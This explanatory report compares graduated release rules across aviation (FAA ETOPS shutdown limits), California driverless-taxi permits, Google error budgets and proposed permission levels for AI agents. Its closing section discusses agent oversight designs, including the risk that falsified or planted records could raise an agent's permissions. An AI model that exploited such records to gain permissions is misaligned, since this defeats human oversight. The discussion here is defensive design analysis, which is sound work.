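# Graduated release of AI capabilities or compute tied to monitored error rates

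## How a graduated release rule works

A graduated release rule, set in advance, expands what a company may do as a monitored quantity falls and restricts it as that quantity rises. In artificial intelligence, the company would be a frontier developer, one of the firms that train the most capable AI models. The developer might gradually receive permission to release a model, permission to turn on a particular capability, or compute, meaning the chips and chip time needed to train and run a model. A developer with few errors would get more, while one whose error rate rose would get less until it had dealt with the cause.

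Regulators and companies already use rules of this kind for aircraft, driverless taxis, banks and software. Some of these rules respond to a count of errors, whereas most proposals for frontier AI respond to what a model can do or to someone's estimate of how dangerous it is. The difference is easy to miss because both kinds of rule are described in terms of thresholds and triggers.

A working rule has seven parts. The indicator is the quantity being monitored. If the indicator is a rate, it needs a measure of use to divide by, such as miles or hours, and an observation window, the period over which events are counted. The threshold is the value at which the permission changes, and the restriction is what the company then loses. The restoration condition is what the company must show to get the permission back. The last part is the person or body that decides whether any of these conditions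 holds.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

Civil aviation has a long-running example that contains all seven. US rules used to keep two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the speed the aircraft can hold on one engine, in case one engine stopped and the other followed before the crew could land. In 1977 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began to grant exceptions, starting with 75 minutes in the Caribbean. It allowed 120 minutes in 1985, which let airlines fly two-engine airliners from the United States to Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. The final rule, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), turned this practice into binding regulation and opened routes beyond 180 minutes. Airlines call the system ETOPS, for extended operations. It grants diversion time in steps, where diversion time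 is the number of minutes an airliner may be from the nearest usable airport.

The indicator is the in-flight engine shutdown. Continental and United objected that the draft definition would count events in which the crew had never shut the engine down. The FAA replied that a shutdown counts only if the aircraft is off the ground. If a pilot cycles the engine's start control, however briefly, that counts as a shutdown even if the engine then runs normally to the destination. An engine that goes out and relights without any action by the crew does not count. Nor does an engine that keeps running but fails to give the thrust the pilot wants, though the airline must still report that event within 96 hours. Many of the comments on the draft were in some way attempts to get fewer events counted or to make the count matter less, and any company under a rule of this kind would have the same incentive.

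Engine-hours measure use, so a twin-engine aircraft that flies for ten hours adds twenty. An airline counts every engine of the type across all its aircraft with ETOPS approval, so the total includes hours on short domestic flights. The denominator is therefore much larger than it would be with ocean crossings alone, but this assumes that engines perform the same on domestic flights as they do over the ocean.

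The observation window is a rolling twelve months. Each month, the airline adds the latest shutdowns and engine-hours and drops those from the same month a year earlier.

Longer diversion times come with lower permitted shutdown rates because the remaining engine has more time to fail. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour diversion and a 1.5 in 10,000 chance during a three-hour one. Lowering the rate to 0.02 reduces the three-hour chance to 0.6 in 10,000 and also makes the first failure, which causes the diversion, less likely.

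Federal aviation regulations set separate engine shutdown thresholds for manufacturers and airlines. Section 21.4 (CustomsMobile copy) requires aircraft and engine manufacturers to send airlines whatever service information is needed to keep the shutdown rate of the world fleet, meaning every aircraft of that type in service, at or below a limit. Section 121.374 (eCFR) sets the rate above which an individual airline must review its own operations. The table converts both sets of thresholds into shutdowns per year for a fleet that flies 200,000 engine-hours a year, or roughly 27 twin-engine aircraft each flying ten hours a day.

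| Permitted diversion time | World-fleet limit, per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 200,000 hours | Airline's review limit, per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once all airlines have made the required fixes | 10, then 4 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Beyond 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 4 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 4 |

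The sum is the rate times 200, since the fleet flies 200 blocks of 1,000 hours: 0.03 × 200 = 6. An airline must act when its rate exceeds the limit, so with 180-minute authority the seventh shutdown in twelve months sets off the review, and with longer authority the fifth. (The regulations treat a special 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific as part of the 180-minute level.)

The lowest step is 0.01, however long the diversion. European regulators preferred a sliding scale that fell from 0.014 to 0.01 as diversion times rose from three hours to ten, but the FAA didn't adopt it. Under the FAA's risk model, a rate of 0.01 made losing both engines to unrelated failures unlikely enough that other dangers mattered more. A single figure also meant the FAA didn't have to reassess the engines every time a manufacturer asked for a longer diversion.

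That reasoning holds only if the two engines fail independently. A mechanic could make the same mistake on both, so section 121.374 restricts work on both engines during one maintenance visit. Where the airline cannot avoid such work, the section requires a second technician or direct supervision. Independence is even harder to assume for AI, because copies of a model share its faults.

### What happens above the limit

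When an airline's rate passes the limit, its approval stays in force while it investigates. The airline must comprehensively review its operations for common causes and systemic errors, and within 30 days it must send its local FAA office a report that includes any corrective action it has taken. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *AC 120-42B* (2008), acknowledges that 30 days may not be enough to find the root cause and allows for further discussion after that.

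Under the 2007 rule, the FAA will not revoke an approval solely because of a high shutdown rate, which was the airlines' main worry. It considers stronger measures only if further shutdowns persuade it that the airline's fixes are not working. If it then finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's own programme, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval. In its guidance, the FAA says an airline need not be penalised for a problem it may not have caused, such as a fault in the engine's design. The FAA takes up design faults with the manufacturer, and can order corrections or withdraw ETOPS approval from the aircraft type altogether.

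Small fleets are a large part of the reason for this caution. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. The fleet accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown produces a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the world-fleet limit of 0.01. Because of the rolling window, the rate stays there for a full year whatever the airline does. A fleet of 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns and remain below 0.01. The higher limits for individual airlines partly solve this problem, since a limit of 0.02 allows the ten-aircraft fleet one shutdown, though not two. But a rate that one event can double is a poor basis for an automatic penalty, and it takes a great deal of use to show that a rate is low.

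The restoration condition follows the same logic. An airline that has lost diversion time gets it back when the FAA is satisfied that it has corrected the problem, with no set shutdown rate to reach. A purely numerical condition would penalize an airline that found and fixed the fault within a week, because the old shutdowns would stay in its average for up to twelve months. The drawback of relying on the FAA's discretion is that the airline cannot tell from the text when its permission will return, and nobody outside can check that the FAA treats two airlines alike.

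The airliner rule is stricter about granting permission than about withdrawing it. Numbers determine which airlines qualify and when a review begins. The airlines do the counting, and officials decide the rest.

### Separate thresholds for tightening and loosening

Suppose the rule were automatic and had a single threshold. A fleet flying 200,000 engine-hours a year keeps its 180-minute authority as long as its rate is no higher than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, which allows four shutdowns. In June the fleet has a fifth, and the airline loses the authority. In July a shutdown from the previous July drops out of the window, so the count returns to four and the airline regains the authority. It loses it again after another shutdown in August. The airline has had to redraw its ocean routes three times over the summer, although its engines have hardly changed.

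Two thresholds prevent this. The airline gains the longer diversion time when its rate is 0.02 or below and keeps it until the rate passes 0.03. With five or six shutdowns in the window, an airline that already has the authority keeps it, while one that is applying has to wait. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to stop the boiler from switching on and off every minute.

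The gap can make a fleet much less likely to lose its permission by chance. If shutdowns occur independently, a fleet whose true long-run rate is exactly 0.02 has about a 37 per cent chance of exceeding 0.02 by luck in any twelve-month window, but only about an 11 per cent chance of exceeding 0.03. The drawback is that a fleet that really is getting worse keeps its permission for longer.

The figures 0.02 and 0.03 are the actual ones for 180-minute flights. CustomsMobile's *Appendix P to Part 121*, a copy of the approval requirements, requires an airline to show before approval that it can achieve and maintain the world-fleet rate, and afterwards holds it to the higher review limit. This is only loosely an example of hysteresis. The airline must show that it can meet the 0.02 rate but need not have recorded a year at it, and exceeding 0.03 leads to a review rather than a loss of authority.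 The FAA also gives a different reason for the gap, which is that the review is meant for cases where the airline's ordinary reliability programme has already failed to keep it at the world-fleet rate.

A minimum stay at each level also reduces flipping. Under the standard route to approval, an airline needs 12 consecutive months with an aircraft and engine type before it may fly 120-minute routes, and another 12 at 120 minutes before moving up to 180. For the longest routes, beyond 240 minutes, Appendix P requires 24 months at 180 minutes or more, at least 12 of them at 240. These waiting periods may not have held airlines back much. The FAA later let airlines substitute other evidence for time in service with the particular aircraft and engine, and by its own account it granted most subsequent approvals that way.

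### Counted errors, measured capability and assessed risk

An incident rate, such as the rate of engine shutdowns, measures past errors. It is the number of times a predefined event has occurred, divided by the amount of use.

A second kind of indicator is measured capability, which a test can establish before anything has gone wrong. ETOPS also uses this kind when it considers how long the fire-suppression system in an airliner's hold lasts, regardless of any record of past fires. An airline that wants the 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific needs an aircraft whose system lasts at least 222 minutes, which includes a 15-minute margin for the approach and landing.

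The third kind is assessed risk, a judgement, often based on a model, of how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. One example is the FAA's calculation that a shutdown rate of 0.01 makes a double engine failure unlikely enough. The FAA couldn't base this on a count of double failures, because the aim was to have none. For the same reason, it counts shutdowns instead of crashes. Shutdowns are common enough to measure and usually harmless, and the FAA uses a risk model to estimate the risk of disaster from their rate. An incident rate for AI would need a similar link between the small failures people can count and the large ones they fear.

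One kind of evidence can substitute for another. When Boeing introduced the 777, the FAA created a route to approval for aircraft with no service record. Instead of showing an acceptable engine shutdown rate, the manufacturer had to show that the new aircraft didn't have the design faults of its earlier ones and put it through rigorous ground and flight tests. Once a twin-engine aircraft approved this way is in service, Section 21.4 requires its manufacturer to track and resolve problems for the world fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours, and then until the shutdown rate is within its limit and the FAA judges it stable. A newly trained AI model also has no service record.

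An airliner with a better fire-suppression system is allowed more freedom, but greater capability in an AI model usually calls for more restraint, as when the model is better at designing weapons or breaking into computers. A rule based on capability can therefore tighten the limits on a developer with a spotless record when a rule based on incident rates would grant it more compute. Neither result is obviously wrong, because an incident rate doesn't reflect the risk of a disaster that has no small precursors, and a capability score doesn't measure how the developer has behaved with the models it already runs.

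*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for developers to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and allows them to add risk estimates and the model's propensities. A propensity is how readily a model does something, as distinct from whether it can. Testers can express it as a rate, similar to a rate of counted errors, except that the errors happen in a test.

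### Compute thresholds, capability commitments and calendars

Governments that have written compute into AI rules have mostly used a fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, describes the two leading cases. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must test it, limit its risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump later revoked the order.

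Such a threshold differs from a graduated release rule in almost every part. It measures an input, and the developer's record has no effect on where it is set. A developer who crosses it takes on duties but loses no compute. The European Commission can change the threshold, but only for everyone at once. The article recommends using it as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and gives a good reason not to rely on it for more. By one estimate, better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would, so a threshold that catches a certain level of capability this year will soon miss it. Some proposals set several thresholds with heavier duties at each. These are graduated in a sense, but the steps depend on the size of the model and not on how safely the developer has run the last one.

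Developers' own commitments mostly depend on the results of capability tests. METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting the deployment of a model, and eight gave conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy, which has a typical structure, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High capability level, and also during development for one that reaches the next level, Critical.

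These commitments have both a threshold and a restriction, so they are closer to the airliner rule than a compute threshold is. They lack the measure of use and the observation window because a test result applies to one model and doesn't require a year of operation. A model does not become less capable, so the developer lifts the restriction by adding safeguards until it judges them sufficient, rather than by getting a better score. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold often takes judgement too, whereas an airline can't dispute whether its rate has passed 0.03. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other developers, and Microsoft argues in its policy that qualitative thresholds are more flexible.

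A release staged by calendar dates is simpler than any of these. The developer opens a model to a few hundred testers, then to paying customers a month later, then to everybody. If each stage depends only on the date, the developer has no indicator to watch. The stages only provide time, which is useful if somebody uses it to look for faults and has the power to stop the next stage. The twelve months an airline spends at 120 minutes are also a calendar condition, but they are combined with a reliability requirement.

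None of the government measures above ties the compute a frontier developer may use to its record of errors. The AI Act's duties apply at a fixed amount of training compute. The Code of Practice leaves developers to define their own tiers. California's Senate Bill 53, the other government text in METR's comparison, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. METR's comparison dates from December 2025, so it can't show whether any government had adopted a graduated rule for compute by December 2026.

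## Fleet limits on driverless taxis in California

California gives driverless car companies more freedom in steps, through a series of permits, much as the FAA grants airlines longer diversion times. The state can also take some of that freedom back. Driverless cars are a closer comparison for frontier AI than airliners, because software does the driving and the company can change it overnight. But California's rules for paid driverless service set no maximum error rate like the FAA's 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collects crash counts and mileage, then uses its own judgement.

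### From a safety driver to paying passengers

Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), nobody may operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road in California except as the state's law and regulations allow. A company starts with a permit to test with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when necessary. A second permit allows testing with nobody at the wheel. Only the third, the deployment permit, lets the company carry the public for a fee, or sell or lease the cars.

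According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete at least 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before moving to the next. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the roads and conditions in which it will operate.

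Taxi services also need the approval of the California Public Utilities Commission, which had allowed the fleet to grow before the DMV restricted it. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two agencies' jurisdictions as overlapping. The city had asked the commission to make driverless cars meet safety requirements before authorising their expansion, and wanted it to reverse the expansion, which the city called unlimited.

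### The Cruise case

In August 2023, a fire engine on its way to a call hit a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after the car entered a San Francisco intersection on a green light. According to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, authorities were investigating this crash and another recent one.

Within a day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet immediately. The reduction would last until the investigation was complete and Cruise had taken corrective action, according to the DMV statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, which implies about 100 and 300 before the cut. The department reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, the local news site Mission Local reported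 the same evening.

This partial restriction had exact limits and a stated condition for lifting it. However, nobody had set in advance how many crashes over how many miles would lead to a cut, and the department had to ask for one.

In another crash on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car at Fifth and Market streets, and the car struck and trapped her. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that the department complained Cruise had failed to disclose the full details. *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, a newsletter article, adds that the department accused Cruise of first providing an incomplete recording, while Cruise said it had shared the material proactively and quickly. According to the department, the footage it first saw ended before the car tried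 to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath.

On 24 October the department suspended two of Cruise's permits, the one for deployment and the one for driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds:

- judging by their performance, the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation;
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology;
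- an act or omission by Cruise had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public;
- Cruise was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension for the safety of people on the road.

None of these grounds involves a rate. Two of them would apply after a single event, and the second is about the company's honesty. A rule based on counted errors needs a ground like the second, because the company usually supplies the count. If the only consequence of withholding a video were a lower count, a dishonest company would get a larger fleet than an honest one.

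The suspension had no set length. The department told Cruise what steps to take to apply for its permits back, and would approve the application only once it was satisfied that Cruise had completed them. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the state had in effect moved it back to the first permit. Cruise had five days to appeal, but instead stopped its driverless taxis nationwide.

### Powers short of suspension

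The department released new regulations for public comment on 25 April 2025, revised them twice, and announced their adoption on 28 April 2026. The regulations authorise the department to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather in which its cars may drive. The department no longer has to rely on a company's agreement, as it did in August 2023.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, in the draft of January 2026, lets the department cut the number of cars operating each day in an area it chooses when a problem does not require full suspension. The department may also close areas or road types to the company, shorten its hours or put a person back in the car. It may do any of this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can ask for the restriction to be lifted by sending data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the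 department must lift it once satisfied.

The draft normally requires 30 days' written notice of a suspension. The department can skip the notice in listed cases, such as misrepresented safety information or an open federal recall of the driving system. A suspension over a recall covers only the recalled vehicles. The draft also rewords the first ground used against Cruise. The department would have to find that deploying the vehicles poses an imminent hazard, which sounds like a harder test than the original wording, that the vehicles are not safe for the public's operation.

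Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that from 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law may send the company a notice of noncompliance, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can also send a message that closes an area to driverless cars, for instance around a fire. Such a closure is the most automatic restriction in the regulations, although an official must first decide to send the message.

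| Step | What is fixed | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving up to the next permit | 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car | Whether the safety case is good enough |
| Leaving an emergency zone | The company must direct its cars out within two minutes | Whether to close the area |
| Answering a traffic notice | 72 hours | Whether the officer issues one, and what the department does about it |
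| Cutting the fleet, area or hours | Nothing | Whether to cut, and by how much |
| Suspending a permit | The list of grounds, and 30 days' notice in ordinary cases | Whether a ground applies, and whether to act on it |
| Lifting a restriction | The department must lift it once satisfied | Whether the fix is sufficient |

The department will have better data for these judgements. It now collects vehicle mileage and reports of collisions, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck. It has dropped the disengagement report, which companies had to file when a test car left autonomous mode. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements included routine and precautionary interventions by the safety driver and gave little insight into safety. A company could have improved its figures by telling its drivers to intervene less. The replacement covers only cases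 when the driver takes over because the system has failed. Industry commenters had asked for the change. Like the airlines, they were arguing for a smaller count, though here the smaller count is probably better.

### How many miles it takes

If California wanted a numerical threshold, it would have to decide which kind of crash to count. The worst crashes matter most, but they are so rare that even a large fleet would have to operate for years before regulators could tell that it has few of them.

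If each trial, such as a mile of driving, fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. After n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a record with no failures would be even less likely.

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

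When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, after 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

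The number of miles required depends on what counts as a failure and how much confidence the regulator wants. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Its figure is 291 million miles, or 67 million at 50 per cent confidence.

Good fleets would often fail such a test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only about a 22 per cent chance of having none. The regulator could allow some deaths, but the test would then require more miles. Allowing one death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n and the required distance to 435 million miles. Allowing three raises them to about 7.8/n and 711 million miles.

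Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes far longer. If its true death rate is 20 per cent lower, the fleet would need to drive about five billion miles to show it, by a standard approximation. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, notes that models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all required billions of miles, and disputes the statistical method behind such estimates when crash counts are low. But a large difference in a common kind of crash shows up quickly.

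### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes the largest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions it reports.

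| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in the first two rows. The difference in the third row is based on only three crashes but is still fairly secure, because the upper bound is 7.8 crashes in 271.3 million miles, or about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

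Bias is a greater worry than chance, because Waymo did the analysis itself. It took its crash data from federally required reports, used methods from peer-reviewed papers, and released the data so that others can repeat the work. It raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for crashes that they never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82. The figure for serious injuries depends on police reports, and Waymo classes a crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. With only three crashes in that category, a few missing reports could change the percentage noticeably.

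The comparison is also limited to surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

It is still unclear how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would be slightly short of the 275 million miles needed to show that it was no worse. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

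Waymo offers simulation as partial evidence instead. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging about the mistakes people make, but they are much weaker evidence about mistakes people would not make, such as driving on with a pedestrian trapped under the car.

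### New software and new cities

The 3/n formula assumes that p stays constant. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes this as the best case, in which nothing changes and all the evidence collected is certainly relevant. An update breaks that assumption because it may fix an old fault or introduce a new one. Since every car runs the same software, a new fault affects the whole fleet at once.

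Waymo's figures combine all its software releases. The company reasonably explains that dividing the miles between releases would leave too few for each. Recent miles also make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. But the combined rate is an average, and the version now on the road could be better or worse than that average.

Discarding the miles driven before each update would be too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. The post similarly criticizes RAND's calculation for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage. It favors estimating how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. That is more realistic, but it requires someone to judge how similar the new version is to the old one. The company that wrote the update knows most about this, but it has an interest in judging the two versions to be very similar.

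Waymo's total mileage grew by roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that rate, if a new release had no serious-injury crashes, under four weeks of driving could be enough to show that it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. The same test for deaths would take about 16 months. A regulator could therefore probably monitor serious-injury crashes between updates, but a threshold based on deaths would usually apply to software that Waymo had already replaced.

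A new city causes a similar problem. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses in San Francisco, but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a rate that is excellent in one city may be mediocre in another. Separating the data by city also leaves less evidence for each one. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of its five areas.

| City | Miles | Upper bound (3/n), serious-injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
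|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that Waymo does better than human drivers. In Austin, the gap is so narrow that a slightly stricter test would not detect it. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's having none is weak evidence by itself. The case that Waymo is safer in Atlanta rests mainly on its record elsewhere. Relying on that record seems sensible, since injury crashes fell by at least 65 per cent in all five areas, but it assumes that the cities are similar.

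The inference is weaker for some of Waymo's next steps. In summer 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, although its safety record includes almost no driving in snow. It was also about to start driverless tests on Dallas freeways and had begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

California asks for new evidence when a company expands. Under the January 2026 draft, a company needs approval before it adds an area, a road type or a vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. For an ordinary car, it must first drive 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. The miles alone prove little. If the car completes them without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury crash rate is still 120 per million miles, about 32 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. A first deployment permit requires 50,000 miles,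 which lowers the bound only to 60. The safety case therefore has to provide nearly all the assurance, and the test miles mainly give engineers a chance to find problems.

Under the draft, a software update needs approval only if it changes the area, road types, speed or other listed conditions. Otherwise, the company decides whether the new version is ready.

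## Software error budgets and permissions for AI agents

Google also has to decide when a new version of its software is ready, and it bases that decision partly on a count of recent failures. Its developers want to release new features quickly, while the engineers who keep its services running want fewer changes, because changes cause outages. Such groups usually bargain informally, but *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook for those engineers, says they can rarely prove that the result reflects more than their negotiating skills. An error budget gives them a number to use instead. The chapter comes from an older edition of the handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering*, which Google has since completely rewritten, so the company's current practice may differ in detail.

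### How an error budget works

The managers of a product set a target, known as a service level objective, for the share of requests that the service must handle successfully. The budget is whatever the target leaves over. With a target of 99.9 per cent, the service may fail 0.1 per cent of its requests:

0.001 × 1,000,000 requests = 1,000 failures

The same target can also be a limit on outage time. Over 30 days it allows:

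0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 minutes = 43.2 minutes

Google generally counts requests, because a service that runs all over the world is almost never down everywhere at once.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out what the team behind an imaginary mobile game does when it has used up its error budget. The team counts failures over the preceding four weeks. If they exceed the budget, it halts every release and change except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. Changes cause roughly 70 per cent of Google's outages, so a halt removes the most common cause. If a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget, the team must investigate it and give at least one repair top priority. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the count or its consequences.

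This is more automatic than the airliner rule or California's permits, since the threshold, the restriction and the restoration condition are all fixed in advance. It also has the drawback that the FAA avoided. Suppose the game handles a steady million requests every four weeks, and a fault one afternoon causes 1,500 failures. Even if the team repairs the fault by evening, those failures stay in the count, and releases stay frozen, for almost four weeks. Thurgood says the policy is not a punishment, but a team in that position might still feel punished.

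An outage uses up budget whatever its cause, even if the fault was in the company's network, on the reasoning that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service running. The cause only affects what developers do during the freeze. Thurgood lets them keep writing features if the network was at fault, but makes them work on reliability if the cause was their own bug.

Google describes halting all releases as a simple on/off technique and says subtler ones work better, such as slowing releases when the error budget is nearly gone. Developers tend to become more careful at that point anyway, because another failure could block their next launch. This all depends on the reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch.

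A team that is struggling to launch new features may loosen its target. Google's *Implementing SLOs* (service level objectives) recommends doing so in most cases where a service misses its target but its customers are satisfied. This is sensible for a mobile game, since the target was only an estimate of what would keep customers happy.

### Trial releases and rollback

An error budget responds to failures that have already happened. To limit how many failures a bad release can cause, Google first sends a small share of traffic to a new release, a practice called canarying.

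Google's *Canarying Releases* uses the example of a new version that fails 20 per cent of requests. If only 5 per cent of traffic goes to it, the overall failure rate is 1 per cent (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). In the mobile game, a full release would use up the budget of 1,000 failures after 5,000 requests, or in a little over three hours. The 5 per cent trial would take 100,000 requests, or nearly three days, to use up the same budget, which gives the team far more time to react.

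The monitoring software compares the trial version's failure rate with that of the old version over the same period. If the gap grows too wide, the software pauses the release and restores the old version, or calls an engineer. Because both versions run at the same time, a network fault would affect both, and the team wouldn't blame it on the trial version. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that such trials can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

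A trial has to be large and long enough to be representative. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, for example, so a trial at a quiet hour would probably miss them. Measuring the failure rate alone is not enough, since a new version could answer every request successfully but take ten times as long. But extra measures cause false alarms, and Google warns that engineers may ignore or disable a trial process that raises too many. It suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most.

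Restoring the old version stops further failures but doesn't undo the earlier ones. Those earlier failures hardly matter if a web page didn't load, but they are a serious problem when the software can send money or delete a database.

### Agents that gain and lose permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks through other software, such as an email account or a trading system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as making a trade or sending an email to an outsider, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting the email. An agent's good record with drafts is therefore a poor reason to let it make trades.

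Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose a design for companies in which each of an agent's skills has its own trust level. A sales agent could assess potential customers by itself but only draft contract terms. There are four levels:

- shadow, where the agent drafts actions but never carries them out;
- assist, where a person approves each draft before the agent acts;
- autonomous-sampled, where the agent acts by itself and a person checks a sample;
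- full, where the agent acts freely and people audit its work afterwards.

A program with fixed rules may lower a skill's level after a severe decline in its results, but only a person may raise it. The agents can't change levels themselves. Larsen and Moghaddam describe the risks behind this asymmetry. The agents work from shared files that include material from outside the company, so some of the information may be false or even planted. If good results raised a level automatically, a falsified record could give an agent permissions that it hadn't earned. A mistaken reduction is less harmful, since it usually just means that someone has to approve drafts that needed no approval. Requiring a person to approve increases gives little protection, however, if that person relies on the same false record.

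An automatic cut in permissions is easier to defend for an AI agent than for an airline under the FAA's rule, because the agent can usually go back to drafting with little disruption, while the airline would lose its ocean routes.

Larsen and Moghaddam do not specify how an agent's ordinary successes and failures should affect its level, so the design has levels but no thresholds for moving between them. They also report no tests of the design.

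Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule that can restore permissions as well as reduce them. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling. Below it, the agent's permissions at any moment depend on what the current evidence supports under the organisation's policy:

permissions now = F(ceiling, current conditions, usable evidence, the claims it supports, policy) ≤ ceiling

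Evidence is usable only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets, and prices then begin to swing violently. The test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the rule can reduce the agent's trading limit, require a person to approve each trade, or allow the agent only to make recommendations, even though the agent has not changed. Its permissions can recover when the evidence applies again or when new tests cover the new conditions, but only the person or organisation responsible can raise the ceiling on those permissions.

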